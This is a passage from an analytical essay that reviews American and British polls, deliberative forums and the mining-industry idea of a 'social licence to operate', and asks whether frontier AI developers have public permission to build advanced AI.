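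Technical training may have the opposite effect. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports that, in a 2018 survey, Americans with computer science or engineering degrees rated problems with AI as less important than others did and tended to support AI development more. Their knowledge could explain this, but so could working in the industry or liking technology. It is therefore hard to say whether a public that knew more about frontier models would want stricter or looser rules.

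### Support for AI development since 2018

The American baseline is Zhang and Dafoe's survey, for which YouGov interviewed 2,000 adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Of those adults, 41% supported the development of AI and 22% opposed it. Another 38% took no side (28% neither supported nor opposed it, and 10% did not know).

Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has since repeated a similar question far more often than any polling company. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated survey that has recruited 11 new Americans every day since 18 April 2024. Jones says it costs him about three dollars a day. Respondents rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−3) to "strongly agree" (+3).

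Average support for developing AI fell from +0.99 over the first 30 days to +0.46 over the last 30 days to 31 May 2026, by which time 8,551 people had taken part. On average, Americans in the survey still leaned towards developing AI, but about half as strongly as two years earlier.

Jones's published ranges for these averages, about 0.05 either way, look too narrow for roughly 330 interviews each. Jones's comparison of men and women implies that answers had a standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread around the average, of about 1.6 points. For 330 people, the margin of error would then be

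1.96 × 1.6 / √330 = 0.17

and the margin on the difference between the two periods would be about 0.24. The fall of 0.53 is more than twice that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Jones estimates that support rose until about 18 April 2025, give or take a few weeks, and then fell by nearly one point a year. Jones calls this analysis speculative and does not link the turning point to any event.

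The series is better at showing gradual change than the effect of a particular event. Each day has only 11 respondents, so the margin of error for one day is almost a full point. Even two separate months have to differ by about a quarter of a point before the change is detectable, so a news story that moved opinion by a tenth of a point would not show up. The results Jones published in June also don't cover the industry appeals of September 2026, though the daily interviews continue.

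The reasons people gave did change, as Zaller's theory would predict. Jones invited respondents to explain their answers, and 5,965 did. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold each year, as arguments about data centres spread. People's reasons for liking or disliking AI seem to depend partly on what they have recently heard about it.

Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. In a weekly survey that Jones ran from 2020 to 2022, average support in mid-April 2022 was 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, equivalent to +0.48 on the newer scale and almost exactly the level of May 2026. But the weekly survey asked people how much they opposed or supported AI development, whereas the daily one shows them a favourable statement to agree with, which probably raises support a little. The daily sample also comes from Prolific, and only about 5% of it is 65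 or older.

Results by age also differ between surveys, which is another reason for caution. Older Americans were less supportive of developing AI than younger ones in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, but slightly more supportive in Jones's, where support fell faster among the young. Young people may really have become less keen on AI, or the older people who join Prolific may be unusually fond of technology.

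Jones concludes that rapid development has "not yet" created a desire to pause AI, but the survey had no question about a pause. A person can support further development and still want it to slow down or stop for six months.

### Do arguments change people's minds?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. People were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

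Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. People in every group still considered immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses more likely than a catastrophe.

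Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. In the second experiment, existential headlines seemed to lower people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, but the larger third experiment did not repeat that result. The findings concern beliefs about risk, so they don't show whether alarming news makes people want a law, or whether any effect on those beliefs lasted beyond the survey.

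A longer argument may shift opinions more, at least with a willing audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event in March 2026 about the danger of superintelligence. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of that danger. He gave a 13-minute talk at the event, followed by a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments.

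Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies faced little interference, at 50.5% in the first survey and 56.9% in the second. Most (61%) chose the same range both times, while 33% chose a higher one and 7% a lower one. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up.

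That pattern fits Zaller's theory, because people with few ideas about a subject have less to weigh against a new argument. But the audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and some may have given a higher number to be polite. The audience also started by putting the chance of catastrophe at one in two, which few members of the public would do.

The Maryland survey is more useful for judging support for regulation, because its participants read arguments from both sides. The most persuasive argument for government tests, about a program that had wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud, was convincing to 84%. The most persuasive argument against them, that federal officials would insert their own political bias, was convincing to 69%. At least 53% therefore found both convincing, which fits the mixture of conflicting ideas that Zaller and Feldman describe.

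Yet 79% then favoured the tests and 20% opposed them. Even if all the opponents and an equal number of supporters had answered at random, about 60% of the sample would have chosen the tests for some reason other than chance. Respondents did not state a preference before they read the arguments, so the survey can't show how many changed their minds.

### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

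A deliberative poll goes further than a survey that presents arguments. Organisers question a sample of the public, give them balanced briefings and time to discuss the subject with one another and with experts, then question them again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several on AI.

One was a forum with Meta, the owner of Facebook, about how chatbots should behave. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports some substantial changes of opinion. Non-users, for example, were at first much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive, but gaps between the two groups generally narrowed because both moved towards each other. This suggests some of the initial difference came from unfamiliarity. The changes also mean that a poll on such detailed questions may be a poor guide to what the same people would think after a weekend of discussion.

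*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a national poll on regulation that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2025. The poll compared 202 people from across the United States who deliberated together with a control group of 273 who did not. With groups of that size, a gap of less than about nine points could be due to chance. The participants discussed a Colorado law on software that makes decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Neither forum covered whether companies should slow or pause development of frontier models.

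Britain has even less evidence of this kind. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a day-long meeting of 99 people that produced recommendations on AI skills, health data and democratic oversight. The participants were people with a professional or other interest in the subject, not a random sample of the public. The report recommends holding a citizens' assembly.

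### Will opinion divide by party?

American politicians disagreed about AI regulation before most voters had heard of ChatGPT. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which Republican officials were consistently less supportive of regulation than Democrats, although the two groups differed less on what AI would do. The gap showed some sign of narrowing, and by the second survey most of the Republicans supported government regulation.

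The public now shows signs of the split that Zaller's theory predicts. In Jones's series, Republicans have been more supportive of AI development than Democrats since December 2024, the month after Donald Trump's election. The gap on whether AI is developing too fast was 22 points in September 2026, after Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown. When Demand Progress told voters which party supported a ban on state AI laws, the gap between the parties more than tripled.

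But Republican voters have only partly followed Trump. Most still wanted more AI regulation in Navigator's October poll. They had also heard mixed messages, since Trump had announced voluntary safety principles for AI companies and Elon Musk had backed a slower pace. It would be a clearer test if Republican leaders united against a particular safety bill and their voters heard about it.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller defends the basic model but says his original theory gave political leaders too much influence and understated opinions that they cannot easily shape. His American examples include racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. Distrust of technology companies or a wish to keep machines under human control might be similar, though nobody has tested this.

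Jones suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party is in government. If so, the current partisan gap would reflect trust in the White House more than views of AI, and it could reverse under a Democratic president.

### Broad but shallow?

Opinions about what AI will do to society fit the description "broad but shallow" quite well. When DSIT asked people in Britain to rate AI's overall impact from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), 58% chose a number between 4 and 7. Only 8% chose the lowest score and 2% the highest. Many of those in the middle could probably lean either way, depending on whether they had just read about a medical discovery or a wave of redundancies.

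It fits the general wish to control AI less well. In the same survey, 80% agreed that legislation was necessary to make AI systems safer, and 59% agreed strongly. The statement was easy to agree with, but so many strong answers are hard to reconcile with indifference. The preference also goes back several years. In 2018, when few Americans can have used a capable chatbot, 82% told Zhang and Dafoe that AI or robots should be carefully managed.

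Views on particular policies for frontier models are much less settled. Support for a temporary halt, for example, depended heavily on the alternative the question offered. Respondents who had never heard that companies were trying to build superintelligence would have had to form an opinion on stopping them during the survey.

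## Do the polls show whether AI developers have public permission?

In both countries, the most common view is roughly that companies may keep building advanced AI if someone tests it and keeps it under control. The polls do not show that the public accepts frontier development as companies now carry it out, or that people would reject it whatever the conditions.

Public permission means that the public accepts that an organisation may carry on an activity that affects them. Companies and campaigners often call it a "social licence to operate", a phrase the mining industry made popular from the late 1990s.

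### The social licence to operate

Jim Cooney, then an executive at a Canadian mining company, used the phrase "social licence" at a World Bank conference in March 1997, and many papers credit him with inventing it. Cooney writes in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'* that the idea came from companies learning to manage the political and social risks around their mines. But Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found earlier examples, including a speech by a Shell director in June 1996 and remarks by the head of an Australian bank that August. In 1995, a British inquiry into the future of business wrote about companies' "licence to operate" in much the same sense.

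Mining companies needed the idea of a social licence because a government permit did not guarantee that they could work without opposition. *Earning a Social Licence to Operate* (Joyce and Thomson, 2000) describes mining projects in Latin America that were legally approved but opposed by people living nearby. It defines a project as having a social licence when society broadly accepts it, starting with its neighbours. A company cannot get this licence from a government or by auditing its own practices.

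AI developers may be acting legally, sometimes only because no law forbids what they do, and may have millions of paying users, but neither fact shows that the public accepts the risks of their work. A mine can likewise have a valid permit and plenty of customers without the village downstream accepting it.

Public permission is also a weaker requirement than individual consent, which a surgeon needs from each patient. If everyone at risk had to consent, one objector could block an airport or a vaccine factory. Public permission can exist while a minority objects, so having it doesn't settle what a company owes that minority.

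Even wide acceptance would not prove that a project was right. *The Normativity of Social Licence* argues that approval by affected communities is one factor to consider but does not settle whether they ought to approve. For example, a town that badly needs jobs might accept a factory that will poison its river.

### What would count as evidence?

Good evidence that the public has given permission for frontier AI would show that the people who bear the risk knew roughly what companies were trying to build and what could go wrong. It would also show that they could have refused, that they accepted the training of such models and not only the products they already use, and that they kept accepting it as the models became more powerful.

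A public vote on frontier development would meet several of these conditions. Repeated surveys of well-briefed people would too, if the questions were about training new frontier models and the answer options included realistic alternatives. Most of the American and British polls meet only one or two.

Vanclay regards the social licence as a metaphor that nobody should try to measure, because acceptance keeps changing and communities grant it through a continuing relationship. He is right that one poll cannot establish a social licence. But a company that says the public accepts its work is making a factual claim, and large surveys are relevant evidence when the "community" has hundreds of millions of members.

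Vanclay also says that companies must earn a social licence and cannot presume they have one. In his view, obvious protest shows that a company lacks a licence, but the absence of protest does not show that it has one. If he is right, developers need positive evidence of acceptance and cannot rely on the fact that most people have stayed quiet.

### The case that the public has withheld permission

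Torres (2026) says in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Frazier (2026), who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, makes a milder claim in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. He thinks the social licence of frontier laboratories is "already under strain", and cites opposition to data centres and doubts about whether most people will share in the gains.

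Many poll results support this view. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly, and majorities in both countries want regulation and safety tests. If people say that an activity is moving too fast and lacks necessary safeguards, it is hard to argue that they accept it as it stands.

In 2026, Gallup and Bentley University found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that people dislike AI companies and their leaders and think they have too much influence on politicians.

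Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier developer Anthropic, accepts part of this diagnosis. The investor Gavin Baker had argued that Amodei's warnings were feeding the backlash against AI. Сизов (2026), in *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»*, reported in August that Amodei replied that the backlash was fundamentally a crisis of trust, because ordinary people do not trust companies, governments or the technology industry and suspect them of looking for new ways to deceive the public. Even if Baker is right about the cause, the public's refusal still counts, unless the warnings were false.

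Most people also do not think companies should make this decision. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. Bryson Gillette reports that technology companies came fourth for both expert-level and superhuman AI, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. This is some of the most direct evidence on permission because the question was about authority rather than feelings towards AI.

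Gallup, though, asked about businesses in general, so respondents may have been thinking of an insurer that uses AI to assess claims rather than OpenAI or Google. Trust fell in the latest year but was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. If 27% trust means that companies lack permission now, they lacked it even more clearly in those years.

Trust and permission don't always go together. Passengers may distrust an airline's management but still accept its flights because an outside inspector checks the planes. Someone may also trust a company's engineers but object to what they are building.

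YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), which surveyed Britons in September, has the same problem. It asked a single question about companies' ability to control their models and to prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. Someone who was confident that companies could prevent hacking, but worried about models evading human control, had to give one answer for both. Confidence in a company's ability also doesn't show that people accept its plans.

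Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they knew what AI could already do, and the lowest-scoring group, about 15%, ranked technology companies first when asked who should decide. Although the companies ranked fourth overall, the public may still want them to have some say. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 54% thought the government should create rules for private AI companies, and about as many thought the companies should work together on a shared set of rules.

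The evidence therefore supports the claim that developers lack public acceptance for the present arrangement, but it does not establish that the public has refused to let them build advanced AI. Most of these answers could come from someone who wants development to stop or from someone who would be satisfied by a competent regulator.

### The case that people give permission by using AI

On this view, people's behavior shows what they accept better than their poll answers do, because using a product takes time and often money, while answering a pollster takes little effort. People have taken up AI very quickly. About half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In October 2026, YouGov reported that half of Britons used AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust.

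The argument rests on public opinion and voting as well as use. Few people want to stop AI altogether, and hardly any choose a candidate because of it. Voters have had years of public warnings and could elect politicians who promise to halt frontier development. They have not done so, and their governments have let companies continue.

Elena Simperl, one of the professors behind King's College London's April survey, came close to this position when she said that the public wanted better tools and was not asking for a slowdown. Investors also follow adoption closely, and a16z's *Marc Andreessen’s 2026 Outlook* (2026) discusses why the AI market still seems to be at an early stage despite rapid adoption. But that is a judgement about demand, and there can be strong demand for a product that the public does not accept.

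The strength of this case is that it includes the benefits of AI. Polls about risk and regulation often leave out what people would lose, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a household budget has a reason to want it. Widespread use is good evidence that most people would object to losing the tools they have now.

But people do not always choose to use AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 70% of UK adults in the university's June survey with Responsible AI UK thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. A worker whose employer installs an AI assistant, or a patient whose doctor uses one, adds to the adoption figures without having chosen to use AI.

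The same survey found that 42% deliberately limited how much AI they used. This group may overlap heavily with YouGov's weekly users, since someone can use a chatbot every week and still keep it away from their bank statements. Gen Z respondents were more likely than older generations to limit their use, but also more likely than Millennials and Boomers to use AI regularly.

People's reasons for limiting their use of AI also had little to do with frontier risk. The most common was concern about privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for working the way they already did (22%). Whether someone uses AI therefore doesn't show whether they support developing superintelligence.

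Elections give only limited support to the claim that AI developers have public permission. In 2024, British voters elected a party that had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, so any permission they gave by voting was conditional on rules that the government has not put in place. American voters had little chance to express a view because the parties offered them no clear choice on frontier AI.

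### Does using a chatbot mean accepting the risks of frontier training?

People who board a plane accept some risk of a crash, because the risk is well known, it comes with the flight, and they can avoid it by not flying. None of these conditions holds for the risk to chatbot users from the developer training a more powerful successor.

In 2024, a large minority of UK adults did not know that leading laboratories are trying to create superintelligence, so many users may not know either. Even for those who do, signing up for a writing tool is poor evidence of their view on that aim.

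AI could also harm people who have never used it. If a future model helped terrorists make a weapon or escaped its developer's control, they could suffer as much as daily users, and cancelling a subscription would not protect anyone. So although users can accept risks to themselves, such as bad medical advice, they cannot accept the risk of a catastrophe on their neighbours' behalf.

David Hume made a similar point in 1748 against the theory that people consent to a government by remaining in its territory. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who does not accept the captain's authority merely because he doesn't jump into the sea. The 70% of Britons who see little prospect of avoiding AI are in a similar position, at least as they see it.

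Kate Devlin, who co-wrote the King's report, says people need "meaningful ways to consent", including a choice about when AI is applied to them and a way to opt out. Companies and employers could offer that for a chatbot or a hiring tool. But this kind of consent cannot cover the largest risks, because nobody can opt out of a world with a dangerous frontier model in it.

Subscriptions give users some influence over AI developers, but they don't show that users approve of frontier training. Users do pay for that training through their subscriptions, and a person who knowingly funds a project shares some responsibility for it. If millions cancelled in protest, investors would notice. But a commuter who buys petrol also helps to fund new oil wells, and few people would take that as proof that he approves of drilling in any particular place.

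Survey answers confirm that using AI does not mean accepting frontier development. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% of American adults thought companies should never build superhuman AI or should wait until it was proven safe. Bryson Gillette reports that 27% of this group had never used AI tools, so roughly 73% had. About 47% of all American adults (0.64 × 0.73) therefore had used AI and held one of these views.

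Heavy users were more favourable, but only 39% of people who used AI daily supported unrestricted development. YouGov found in December 2025 that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, and concluded that exposure to the technology had not built trust. But a single poll cannot show how exposure affects people's views over time.

### The case that polls cannot settle it

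Permission usually requires someone with the authority to give it. A planning committee approving a building knows the plans, makes a decision and can be held to it. A poll respondent only gives an opinion, and nothing happens if she changes her mind in the next question. On this view, even 90% support in a poll would not authorise frontier development, because nobody asked the respondents to authorise anything.

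Vanclay's objection to measuring a social licence supports a similar conclusion, as does the argument in *The Normativity of Social Licence* that actual approval does not settle what people ought to approve. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler and colleagues warn that results on AI depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. They also think that public opinion research can help policymakers write better rules.

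This position explains why each side can cite polls that support its view. Pollsters have asked Americans whether AI is developing too fast, whether it needs rules and whether they would temporarily ban it. They have rarely asked whether a named company should be allowed to train a model with specified risks under specified supervision, which is the kind of question a licensing body would have to answer.

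But the argument does not show that polls are irrelevant. Public permission, as mining companies used the term, means acceptance rather than a formal decision. Acceptance is partly an attitude, which surveys can measure at least roughly. If a mining company claimed that a valley welcomed its mine and a sound survey found that most residents did not, the company could not reasonably dismiss the survey for having no legal force.

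Polls are also more useful for challenging a claim of permission than for establishing one. A poll can challenge the claim just by showing that many of the people affected do not accept the present terms, and existing polls do this fairly well. Establishing permission would require evidence that people understood the project, could refuse it and accepted it anyway, which pollsters have hardly tried to collect.

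### Can a poll speak for the public?

The dispute over what polls represent is much older than AI. George Gallup, founder of the Gallup polling organisation, argued in the 1930s and 1940s that polls strengthened democracy. Elections are infrequent and combine many issues in one choice, so they cannot show a government what people want on each issue. Between elections, politicians hear mainly from organised interests. A poll gives equal weight to people who have no lobbyist.

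That argument applies well to AI, because the industry has well-funded political groups while frontier safety has barely affected how people vote. Without polls, a senator might mistake the companies' enthusiasm for the public's.

The American sociologist Herbert Blumer disagreed in 1948, saying that pollsters treated the public as separate individuals whose answers counted equally. In his account, real public opinion forms through groups that argue, organise and put pressure on people in power, and some groups have far more influence than others. A politician cannot learn from a random sample which people will act on their opinions. Blumer accepted that polls could predict elections, because elections also count individuals separately and equally.

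Blumer's criticism helps to explain why a 70% majority for AI safety rules can have less effect than a few hundred residents who turn up to oppose a data centre. It is less damaging to polls as evidence of permission. If a frontier model put everyone at risk, there would be good reason to count everyone equally, including people who never organise or write to a politician. Polls count people this way, which Blumer treats as a flaw in describing political power, but it may be an advantage in finding out whether people accept the risk.

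The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made a more serious objection in his 1973 essay *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*. He argued that pollsters wrongly assume that everybody can form an opinion, that all opinions have the same value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. Adding up answers to a question that many respondents had never considered creates the impression of a public will that was not there before.

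Bourdieu's point about the choice of questions is especially hard to dismiss. Campaign groups, news organisations and companies have decided what to ask about AI, and their questions reflect disputes among people who already follow the subject. A respondent may care most about who profits from AI or whether her children will find work, but the pollster asks whether she prefers a pause or mandatory standards.

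Still, his objection is stronger against a detailed figure, such as support for a six-month pause, than against a pattern that appears across many surveys with different sponsors and wording. Americans and Britons who have never heard of frontier training can have a real and settled view that companies should not be the only judges of their own safety. That view casts doubt on the claim that developers have unconditional public permission, though it is too general to justify allowing or forbidding a particular model.

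### Permission with conditions

If asked whether companies may build advanced AI, many people would probably say yes, with conditions. About a third of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey would accept superhuman AI once developers had proven it safe, and most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll preferred mandatory standards to a temporary halt.

Gallup found in 2025 that 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. Few people would reject such a general statement, so the figure is weak evidence of how strict the public wants the rules to be. It does show that almost no one supports giving AI developers permission without any conditions.

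British answers are similar. In a YouGov survey about how to prevent "rogue AI outbreaks", 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their systems caused, 61% supported stricter government regulation of AI testing, and only 24% favoured self-regulation and voluntary codes. The phrase "rogue AI outbreaks" probably encouraged people to choose strong measures. Even so, only 42% supported independent audits before deployment, so a general wish for oversight does not mean that most people support every form of it.

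Conditional permission does not take effect, even in part, until its conditions are met. If a landlord says a tenant may keep a dog once the garden has a fence, the tenant may not keep one before the fence is built. Developers could rely on the public's conditional acceptance only if the tests and oversight existed and people had reason to believe they worked.

Many doubt that the conditions will be met. Bryson Gillette reports that half of Americans expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and a plurality expected the same of superhuman AI. These people may have resigned themselves to AI development without accepting it, so their prediction should not count as permission.

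The conditions are also vague about when they apply. Most questions on safety testing concern a model's release, but some of the gravest risks could arise while a company is training or testing it. A person who wants tests before release may assume that nothing dangerous can happen earlier, so their permission to sell a tested model would not automatically cover creating one.

Some opponents have made their own demands conditional. A photograph in Gardels's *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026) shows a march in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Meta and Google DeepMind. The marchers wanted a pause until legislation provided safety measures and democratic controls. By Vanclay's test, a visible protest means the companies lack a social licence, but a march shows only that some people refuse permission, and these marchers had named terms on which development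 could resume.

Someone would also have to judge whether developers had met the conditions. Frazier proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would get a three-month briefing on AI and then serve for two years. The council would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. Developers would have to train models on one of the three to win federal contracts.

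A council like this would have real authority and be much better informed than poll respondents. But it would decide how models behave, not whether companies should build more powerful ones. Developers could also ignore it if they were willing to give up government business. Frazier admits that earlier attempts have disappointed, including Facebook's votes on its own policies, which failed because few users took part.

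*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* makes a different criticism of companies' efforts to gather public input. It argues that orderly consultation is not enough and that the public must be able to contest decisions. A frontier AI company that asks 1,000 people how its chatbot should discuss religion has consulted the public, but those people still have no way to object to its next training run.

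### Who is missing from the polls?

Even perfect polls in the United States and Britain would cover only about 5% of the world's people. A global catastrophe caused by a frontier model would also affect people in Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia, whose views no survey of American or British adults can represent. They might be more enthusiastic or more worried about AI than Americans are.

Joyce and Thomson wrote about governments in distant capitals that granted mining rights over land where other people lived. Those communities bore the risks while the wealth went elsewhere, and Joyce and Thomson concluded that acceptance had to begin with them. By the same reasoning, Americans and Britons could accept the risks of AI for themselves, but not on behalf of people abroad who had no part in the decision and might receive few of the benefits.

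The same problem exists within a country. *AI backlash is brewing*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, compares AI with the trade liberalisation of the 1990s, when national gains hid heavy losses in particular places. A national majority in favour of AI could likewise include few of the workers who lose their jobs to it or the people who live beside a data centre.

No government asks the whole world before it allows a risky technology, and requiring this would block many useful ones. Going without worldwide consent is tolerable for most technologies, because the worst accident would stay within a region or an industry. The case for consulting people elsewhere grows stronger as the possible harm becomes wider and harder to reverse. Pollsters could in principle survey adults in every country, but children and people not yet born, who would also live with the results, would still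 have no say.
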